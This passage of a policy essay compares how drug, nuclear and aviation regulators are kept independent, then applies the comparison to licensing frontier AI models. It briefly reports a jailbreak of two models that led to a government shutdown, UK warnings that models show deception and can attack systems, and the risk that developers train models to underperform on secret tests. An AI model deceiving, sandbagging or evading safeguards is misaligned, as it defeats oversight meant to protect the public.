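| Multi-member commission | The NRC's five members | The president, with Senate consent, for staggered terms | By statute, the president only for cause; now probably for any reason |
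| Management board | EMA executive director | The board, from candidates the European Commission proposes | The board, if the Commission proposes it |

When an agency has a single head, everyone knows who is responsible, but a call from the White House carries an implied threat of dismissal. A commission with members from both parties and staggered terms takes a president years to reshape, if the members are protected from dismissal, but it works more slowly and its members can blame one another. The European Medicines Agency's board has one member from each EU country, along with representatives of the European Commission, the European Parliament, patients, doctors and vets. No single government can dismiss the agency's director. But few European voters could name anyone on the board, and the European Commission, a political body, still makes the final decision on each drug.

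In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed the president to remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Trump alleged none of these. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected such commissions.

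The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power. An agency uses it whenever it carries out a law against private parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), this includes writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court. Refusing a company permission to sell its product would almost certainly count too.

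The FDA commissioner and the FAA administrator had no such protection to lose, although the administrator serves a five-year term. The ruling matters more for the NRC and for any licensing commission that Congress might create. Trump had already fired one NRC member in June 2025. A new commission for AI models would have the same problem, and the White House already directs the US centre that tests these models.

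On the same day, the Court let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, keep her job. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision, *Trump v. Cook*, as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's distinct history. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the holding was "in serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to Talking Points Memo. On either reading, a licensing body founded in the 2020s could hardly claim a history like the central bank's.

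The Court did not decide whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom an agency head appoints, such as the directors who sign drug approvals. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for the civil service, though other precedents still protect it. Losing that protection could do more damage than losing a commissioner, because an agency's head relies on its scientists to report when a drug doesn't work.

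Congress can still limit presidential control indirectly. It can require Senate consent for more posts, prescribe the procedure for each decision, or set a quorum or supermajority requirement. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the minority a veto. The threshold would have to stay at four no matter how many seats were filled. Otherwise, a president could get around it by firing the minority members and leaving their seats empty.

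When a licensing commission has too few members for a quorum, it cannot approve anything or withdraw a licence on safety grounds. Applicants therefore have a reason to press the president to fill the empty seats.

### The case for political control

Scientists can estimate how many patients a drug will save and how many it will harm, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths from side effects are worth accepting for earlier treatment. Voters can't remove them if they choose badly. The Court's majority argued that officials whom the president can dismiss remain accountable to him, "and the President to the people". It also doubted that protected agencies are independent in practice, since they often end up serving congressional committees.

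The argument for letting elected leaders overrule a licensing body has some force. Officials tend to fear blame for a harmful approval more than for a slow one, and an elected leader who wants faster decisions may be correcting that bias. Without the power to overrule the body, elected leaders also cannot correct it when it is too timid or too close to the industry.

But the argument supports government control over the standard much better than over a single application. If a government decides that drugs for fatal diseases may reach the market on weaker evidence, it can publish that rule, apply it to every company and defend it at an election. If it calls the regulator about one company's drug, voters probably won't hear of it, and the company can offer something in return.

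### Emergency contraception

Plan B One-Step is a pill that can prevent pregnancy after sex. In 2011 girls under 17 needed a prescription for it, and its maker, Teva, asked the FDA to drop that requirement. The agency's reviewers concluded that younger girls could use it safely without a doctor, and Margaret Hamburg, the commissioner, agreed. On 7 December Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary and Hamburg's superior, ordered her to refuse Teva's request. No health secretary had previously overruled the FDA in public on a drug approval.

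Sebelius argued that about a tenth of girls can become pregnant by the age of 11 and that Teva's studies had not covered them. Hamburg issued a statement the same day explaining why she disagreed. In April 2013 a federal judge found that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification, and ordered the FDA to lift the age limits. The government dropped its appeal in June, and the FDA approved the pill for all ages.

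In 2004 the FDA had refused an earlier request to allow sales without a prescription, after its advisers voted 23 to 4 in favor. The refusal came from inside the agency and looked like an ordinary scientific decision. More than a year later, Congress's auditors reported that senior managers had been unusually involved, and that the officials who would normally have signed the decision disagreed with it and had not signed. Sebelius had the legal power to overrule Hamburg, and because she did so openly and gave her reasons, a judge could test them. The 2004 refusal is more worrying because it took an audit to show that anything unusual had happened.

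### The priority vouchers

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced vouchers promising a decision within one or two months, instead of the usual 10 to 12, for drugs that served national priorities such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Makary awarded the first nine in October, according to Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026). A company could apply with a 350-word statement, and some got vouchers without applying.

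*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the White House repeatedly announced drug companies' price cuts alongside vouchers for the same companies. When Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk agreed to charge less for their obesity drugs, FDA staff had to rush to vet vouchers for both in time for Trump's news conference. The vouchers were probably worth a lot even though companies can't resell them, because an older kind, which only shortens a review to six months, sold for $150 million or more in 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lawmakers probe FDA's new priority voucher program*.

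Accounts of who made the decisions differ. The FDA said that review teams made independent recommendations, a council of senior officials discussed them, and the relevant FDA centre decided under the usual legal standard. Staff told Perrone that the senior officials, led by Vinay Prasad, voted and that the reviewers had no vote. The head of the drug centre declined to sign approvals under the scheme because of doubts about its legality, and so did the next official asked. The Associated Press (2026) reported that a congressman, Jake Auchincloss, wrote that the FDA's legal office had not been consulted.

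This affected the review of Lilly's obesity pill. The check of a new application usually takes 60 days, but Lilly wanted it done in one week and accepted two weeks. One person involved said that data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

The vouchers have a reasonable defence. Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks the law gives a commissioner wide discretion over how to organise reviews. The FDA has approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, and approved several of them eight months or more sooner than usual, according to McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*. The FDA also delayed two reviews, partly over safety concerns that included a patient's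 death, so a voucher didn't guarantee approval on time. It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews missed anything.

The scheme fits political interference better than capture, because the White House wanted the price cuts and was offering something in return. Reviewers can face the same pressure in either case. Janet Woodcock, who used to run the FDA's drug centre, thought the rush penalised the review staff and probably every other applicant waiting for them. Richard Pazdur, another former head of the centre, believed a "firewall has been transgressed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA drug chief warns about focus on speed in voucher plan*.

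Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denies this. Career scientists again control the timetable for the nine drugs still in it. Congress never passed a law creating the vouchers and the FDA never wrote regulations for them, so the scheme could begin with an announcement and fade when one official left. Protections for reviewers that rest only on custom can be removed just as easily.

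### Vioxx and the FDA's safety office

Officials who approved a product find it hard to conclude later that they were wrong. They accepted the company's evidence once, and withdrawing the approval invites questions about why they did. They may also sincerely believe that the new evidence against the product is weak.

The FDA approved Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck, in 1999. A large trial the next year found several times as many heart attacks in patients on Vioxx as in those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA and Merck did not agree on new label wording until April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx as with a placebo.

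That November, David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety told a Senate committee that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and other serious heart problems in the United States. He said his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions. FDA managers disputed his estimate, which applied risks from a few studies to millions of patients. But no one disputed that his office could only advise, and that the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, decided whether to change the label or seek a withdrawal.

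Some senators proposed a separate safety centre with its own powers. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended in 2006 that the two offices share authority instead. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and new safety studies, but left both jobs in the same drug centre. Until then the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a warning, and an independent safety office would have had the same weak powers, so the case doesn't settle how much of the delay came from reluctance to admit a mistake.

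A safety office can also be too severe, because staff whose only job is to look for harm have little reason to weigh a drug's benefits. Graham and some colleagues later wanted the diabetes drug Avandia taken off the market because of the risk of heart attacks. The FDA restricted it heavily in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a re-examination of the main trial found no increased risk.

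### The EMA's safety committee

The EMA has partly separated drug licensing from the review of side effects. Since 2012 its Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee has reviewed the side effects of drugs already on sale. A committee with different members recommends approval, though many members of both come from the same national agencies. For drugs authorised across the EU, the safety committee sends its recommendation to the approval committee, which must explain any disagreement.

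In January 2014 the safety committee recommended suspending Protelos, an osteoporosis drug, because of heart attacks and blood clots. The approval committee disagreed the following month and kept the drug on sale for patients who had no alternative treatment and no history of heart disease. The approval committee may have been right, since some patients needed the drug. Doctors could read both committees' opinions, whereas in the Vioxx dispute the public learned about the disagreement only after the drug had left the market.

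### A board that can only recommend

Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. Until then it was part of the same department as the FAA, whose work it often had to criticise. The board determines the probable cause of a crash and recommends changes. It can't license an aircraft, write a safety rule or fine anyone, and people may talk more freely to investigators who can't punish them. The FAA must answer the board's recommendations but may reject them, and courts can't use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

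The National Transportation Safety Board's best-known success was its investigation of two crashes of older Boeing 737s. The first, in Colorado in 1991, killed 25 people, and the board could not determine the cause. The second, near Pittsburgh in 1994, killed 132. After more than four years, the board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder the opposite way from the pilots' command, and it then revised its finding on the Colorado crash. The FAA had certified that rudder system in 1967 and ordered a redesign in 2002. An agency defending its own certificate could easily have blamed the pilots, because pilot error was a plausible explanation for both crashes.

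The ValuJet fire shows the limit of this arrangement. The board had identified the danger eight years before the crash, but the FAA required detectors and extinguishers only after 110 people had died. The board reports that regulators and companies eventually adopt about four-fifths of its recommendations, but that figure includes late changes and some that would have happened anyway.

Comparing countries with and without separate investigators would provide stronger evidence. That is now hard in aviation, because international rules require every country to have an investigation authority independent of its regulator. The evidence therefore comes mostly from case histories, which support separating the search for causes from licensing better than they support taking away the licensing body's power to act. Someone with authority over the licence still has to act on the investigators' findings.

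The NTSB is separate from the regulator but still relies on industry. Under its party system, manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help investigate crashes involving their own aircraft, because these engineers understand the equipment. The companies may learn the direction of an inquiry before the victims' families do, and may have a large financial stake in its outcome.

The board is also exposed to politics. Its five members serve five-year terms, and the statute lets the president remove them only for cause. Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and senators asked for his reinstatement in a letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). In March 2026 Trump fired a second member, Todd Inman, a Republican, leaving the board short-staffed with more than 1,000 investigations open (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a ‘political hit job’*). The White House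 cited reports of drinking on the job and harassing staff, which Inman denied (Transport Topics, *White House Says It Fired NTSB Member Over Misconduct*). The Senate had already confirmed Brown's replacement while his lawsuit was pending (Epstein, 2026, *Another NTSB Board Member is Prematurely Dismissed*).

*Slaughter* may apply less clearly to the NTSB than to the NRC. The Court left open whether an agency with no executive power could keep its protection, and a board that only investigates and recommends comes close to having none. But the NTSB also hears appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended, and the Court counts such decisions as executive. Congress might protect the investigators better by moving those appeals to another body.

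### Publishing reviews and refusals

Outsiders can check all three separations if they can read what the licensing body's staff wrote. A 2007 law requires the FDA to publish its review documents, including a summary of disagreements within the review team, soon after it approves a drug with a new active ingredient. These documents can show whether officials relaxed a standard to help an industry, whether a political appointee overruled the reviewers, and who had warned of a danger that later appeared.

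Refusals have mostly stayed secret. An FDA regulation bars the agency from disclosing that an unapproved application exists, according to *FDA releasing complete response letters for drugs and biologics* (Jungman, 2025). The public therefore used to depend on what companies chose to reveal about their complete response letters. A 2015 analysis found that companies did not disclose 85 per cent of the safety and efficacy problems in those letters, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). In seven cases the FDA had cited more deaths among treated patients, but only one company's press release mentioned them.

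Companies were even less open about applications that the FDA had declined to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 refuse-to-file letters and 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal in them.

The FDA published more than 200 complete response letters in July 2025. In September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones as it sent them. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that analysts think companies then became more forthcoming about rejections. This is plausible, because a misleading press release is risky when investors can soon read the letter.

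In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA, complaining that the agency had not blacked out confidential information or involved companies enough. The agency paused publication of its complete response letters that month. Another company, Capricor, had objected that its letter appeared without notice and misread its data. These are fair complaints about procedure, and companies should have a chance to mark trade secrets and publish a reply, but the complaints don't justify hiding why a regulator thought a drug was unsafe. The FDA planned to propose a rule in October to give the releases a firmer legal basis (BioCentury, *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures*, 2026). The releases still appeared to be on hold in November (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026).

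Other regulators vary in how much they disclose about drugs they do not approve. The EMA publishes its reasons for refusing a drug, and it published its doubts about Aplidin even though PharmaMar had withdrawn the application. According to *New drug submissions in Canada*, Health Canada considered 272 new drugs between December 2015 and the end of 2022, did not approve 15 of them, and generally gave few or no details of the problems it had found.

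Reviewers who expect their memos to be published may write less frankly or settle disagreements by telephone. A legislature can reduce that risk by requiring each reviewer to sign and date a recommendation before senior officials decide, and requiring anyone who overrules it to give a written reason. If the FDA had been under such a duty in 2004, the public would not have needed an audit to learn who had disagreed about Plan B.

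## Who would license general-purpose AI

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all let developers release general-purpose AI systems without a licence, but a US government order led one developer to take two models offline in June 2026. The White House keeps secret its procedure for reviewing the most capable AI models, whereas the FDA has published hundreds of letters rejecting drugs.

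In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body with strong conflict-of-interest rules, but Congress created neither.

For each existing arrangement, it helps to ask who decides, whether developers must comply, who pays, who runs the tests, and what prevents the testers from having a stake in the result.

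### Voluntary review before release

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that invites developers to show the government their models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners.

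Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't use the order as grounds to sue. Developers pay no fee. The order calls for safeguards on the developer's secrets but adds no rules about testers who own shares in the developer or a rival. Section 208, the criminal law on officials' financial interests, still applies to these testers, as it does to FDA reviewers.

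The order's 30 days were a compromise between the 90 days in an earlier draft and the 14 that some industry officials wanted. Trump had been due to sign the earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Even the FDA's first check of a drug application can take twice as long as the order allows. AI models go out of date much faster than drugs, so a review as long as the FDA's would probably use up much of a model's commercial life. But 30 days leaves little time to investigate anything surprising.

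The order gave agencies until 1 August to work out the details. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Three days after the deadline, more than a dozen companies sent people to the White House to go through it, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials told them that the review would not, for now, cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

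Keeping the hacking tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. There seems less reason to keep the public from knowing what happens after a worrying result. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking for the criteria. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the scheme was voluntary in name only, because a company could hardly refuse once the White House had decided that its model was a security risk.

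### The 18-day shutdown

On Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic saying that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

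The letter came about a day after the first warning. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way to "jailbreak" the models, or bypass the safeguards that stop them from helping with dangerous tasks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary about it. Rasser notes that it is still unclear whether any third party checked the claim before Lutnick acted. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

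Officials gave a different account. One told FOX Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. If that is right, officials may have thought they had no gentler options left. No law had been written for the purpose, so Lutnick relied on export controls. Lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner who types a question to a model on an American server has received an export. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers.

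Amazon competes with Anthropic by building its own AI models, although it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. In Europe, the Hopveus judgment would bar an expert with a comparable tie from re-examining a drug. A licensing body should still accept a warning from a competitor, because the competitor may be the only company with the skill to find the flaw. But the body's own staff should reproduce the flaw before it acts, which might have taken a day or two in this case.

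Access to the models returned in stages. By 27 June the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a small approved group, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic trained new filters, which it said blocked the reported techniques 99.9 per cent of the time, and the federal AI testing centre stress-tested them. Anthropic expected the filters to flag more harmless coding requests. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

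Transformer called the arrangement an AI licensing regime, though "not the one anyone asked for", and *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "our new ad hoc licensing regime". The label is reasonable, since for 18 days Anthropic needed official permission to offer the models to foreigners. But the arrangement lacked the published standard, written reasons and route of appeal that let an applicant or the public judge a licensing decision. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the episode as "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". OpenAI was also affected. At the end of June it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved the users one by one, according to Yicai.

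The personality conflicts were public. In March, after Anthropic tried to restrict the uses of its models, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Rasser, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with "a god-complex". Some people see the June letter as retaliation, but no public evidence proves it, and Rasser's argument doesn't depend on it. Section 208 would not have required anyone to step aside, because dislike of an applicant is not a financial interest.

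Rasser also thinks that letting unchecked corporate claims decide public outcomes is "the very definition of capture". Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that Amazon meant to steer policy for its own benefit and that the public was worse off as a result. Nobody has shown both yet, and if the flaw was as dangerous as officials feared, the shutdown may have been the right decision. The case for a licensing body is that nobody outside the government can tell whether it was.

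### The September accord and its auditors

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company promised four layers of checks. First, the company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

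Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements. The signatories accepted that governments might later turn the accord's steps into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord had no dates until December, when the six companies agreed on some with a White House task force. SpaceX now appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

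| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. An auditor who signs a contract in December may not know what standards the company will be measured against, and the company can shape its standards with a particular auditor in mind. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

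Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its safety controls to judge whether they work, whereas Europe's notified bodies may not assess what they designed.

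Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells AI audits. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor argues for rules, partly because they would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. This is the kind of request Stigler described, since minimum qualifications keep out cheap competitors. Even so, the underpaid and nearly worthless audits in Gujarat suggest that the auditors are right about the danger of undercutting.

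Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. Those would help, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. The Gujarat experiment changed both who chose the auditors and who paid them.

The task force that agreed the dates is also supposed to oversee the accord. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that it adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws. Its leaders warned companies that late reporting of incidents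 "will not be tolerated". The accord sets no penalty for late reporting, though after the events of June a company might well suspect that the government would find a way to punish it.

Michael, who called Amodei a liar, is a vice chair and will build the system developers will use to report incidents. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Neither man's history proves that he would favour or punish anyone. But Section 208 applies mainly to interests an official still has, whereas the EMA would ask harder questions of a drug expert who had recently worked for an applicant or publicly insulted one.

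### The federal testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main civilian tester of AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until this autumn. It evaluates models that companies choose to share, and it can't stop a release.

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. A drug company pays the FDA almost half of CAISSI's annual budget to review one application. The director hired in April left within days, and a successor resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems, and in August members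 of Congress began asking why.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, head of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

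The reported move could help the centre, because people who work near the president tend to get more attention and CAISSI badly needs money. But critics fear that White House staff could alter or bury its findings to please the industry, and if the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would have no way to find out. The halt came before the reported move, so the move didn't cause it. White House influence may have begun before the halt, though, because Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre about six months earlier, in the spring.

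OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI, a federal testing centre, more money and support. This suggests that the company does not want weak oversight, unless it expects a friendly CAISSI to prevent stricter oversight.

### Brussels, London and the American states

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Its AI Act puts the European Commission in charge, acting through its AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for access to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more, and it can order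 a model off the market.

Despite these powers, a developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval before release. The Office has to find a problem before it can intervene, as the FDA does with a dietary supplement. It also has the same conflict of interest that the FAA had before 1996, because the Commission set it up both to encourage the use of AI in Europe and to enforce the rules.

A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. Members must be independent of AI developers, may not take instructions from anyone, and have to declare their interests publicly. These rules are stricter in principle than the EMA's, which let an expert with a current company contract work on unrelated medicines. They may also be harder to apply, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the few companies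 that build them. The AI Act has no equivalent of the EMA's detailed table of which ties matter, for how long and for which tasks, so the AI Office has to manage those cases itself.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body with no power to license, fine or forbid. Taxpayers fund it, and civil service rules restrict its staff's outside interests and later jobs. Developers give it access voluntarily, so a company that disliked a harsh report could withhold its next model. This risk has not stopped the institute from publishing critical findings so far. Last summer, according to Yicai, it published test results and warned that leading models were showing new levels of deception and could attack other systems on their own.

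American states have gone further than Congress. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest developers of these models must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has followed with its own law. California's and New York's laws require disclosure but not prior approval. Developers can also fall below the thresholds if they reach the same abilities with less computing.

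| Arrangement | Who decides | Binding? | Who pays | Who tests | Conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US review before release | The NSA director picks the models | No | Taxpayers | Federal staff | General federal ethics law |
| June export letter | Commerce secretary | Yes | Taxpayers | Amazon, later CAISSI | Federal ethics law for officials, none for Amazon |
| White House accord | Each company | No | Each company | An auditor the company hires | None defined |
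| EU AI Act | European Commission | Yes, but with no approval before release | EU budget, and developers for their own tests | Developers, and the AI Office if it chooses | Panel members independent of developers, with public declarations |
| UK institute | Nobody | No | Taxpayers | Institute staff | Civil service rules |
| California law | The developer, subject to lawsuits by the state | Yes | Developers for their own tests | Developers | None for testers |

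Of the entries in the table, only the June letter worked like a licence, and it was not based on a published standard. The accord is the only arrangement that promises an outside check on every signatory, but each signatory picks the person who does the check.

### What Congress and the companies want

On 29 September, the day of the White House signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made reviews of AI models mandatory. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act is before the House of Representatives.

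The companies disagree about what should come next, and their positions tend to suit their businesses. As Yicai describes them, OpenAI wants to replace different state laws with one national standard, by having several states pass similar laws that Congress could then adopt. Anthropic supports compulsory testing and independent assessment, and opposes overriding state laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which back open-weight models, oppose early restrictions on models themselves and argue that open models help competition and cyber defence.

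In an essay published the same month the government blocked two of Anthropic's own models, Amodei wrote that officials should be able to stop or discourage the release of any model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Licensing may give Anthropic an advantage, because it can afford tests that smaller rivals can't. But strict licensing can be worth having even if it favours large firms, as drug regulation probably is.

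### Approval on the FDA's model

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, favours an approval process like the FDA's. The main attraction is that developers would have to show a model was safe enough before selling it. In June, by contrast, officials had to act on a day-old report about a model already in use.

The term "FDA-style" leaves most of the other questions open. Congress could copy the FDA's ban on owning shares in regulated companies without copying its practice of negotiating deadlines with those companies every five years. The president can dismiss the FDA commissioner for any reason, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably has to allow the same for the head of an AI licensing agency.

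Rasser proposes a security review agency, created by law, with emergency powers short of shutting a model down. It would have proper funding and safeguards against capture, and would work towards mutual recognition of reviews with allied countries. The emergency powers seem the most valuable part. If Lutnick had been able to order a two-week restriction on the affected abilities, with written reasons and a quick appeal, Anthropic's ordinary customers might have lost very little. Mutual recognition would save developers from repeating the same tests in several countries, but it can also spread one regulator's mistakes, as it did when EASA accepted the American certification of the 737 MAX.

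### A FINRA for AI

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Almost every firm that trades shares for the public has to join FINRA, and their fees fund it. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, has to approve its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

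FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors. Public governors cannot have any material business relationship with a broker. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-sized firm and three from large firms. The remaining industry seats go to particular branches of the industry. The firms therefore have substantial influence, but the public governors can outvote the industry governors if they vote together.

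Such a body could pay technical staff more than the civil service does, which is an advantage in a field with so few experts. It would also avoid the worst feature of the accord, because every developer would face the same examiner and could not switch to a more lenient one.

An AI body modelled on FINRA would have too few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, hardly any of which could harm it by complaining or leaving. Only six companies signed the White House accord. If they funded the body equally, each would provide about 17 per cent of its budget. A board with three seats for large firms would have room for half of them at once. It would also be hard to find public governors who know the technology and have no ties to its makers, a problem the EU may face in filling its scientific panel.

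FINRA's examiners did not catch Bernard Madoff, who had sat on the board of its predecessor and ran the largest known investment fraud in history. This failure is weaker evidence against industry funding than it looks, because the fraud ran through a part of Madoff's business that FINRA did not regulate, and because the SEC, a government agency, also missed it despite receiving detailed warnings for years.

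A private body also can't have the final say over a licence. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private organisation may use on its own. A private licensing body for AI would need a government agency above it with enough staff to check its work. CAISI could not do that on its present budget.

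Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed a softer plan in which an industry-backed body under federal supervision would verify voluntary safety audits, according to Yicai. Brokers can't opt out of FINRA, but if developers could opt out of Walker's body, it would have a reason to avoid offending them.

### Examiners inside the developers

The *Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would place examiners inside the companies that build the models. American bank regulators already do something similar at the largest banks.

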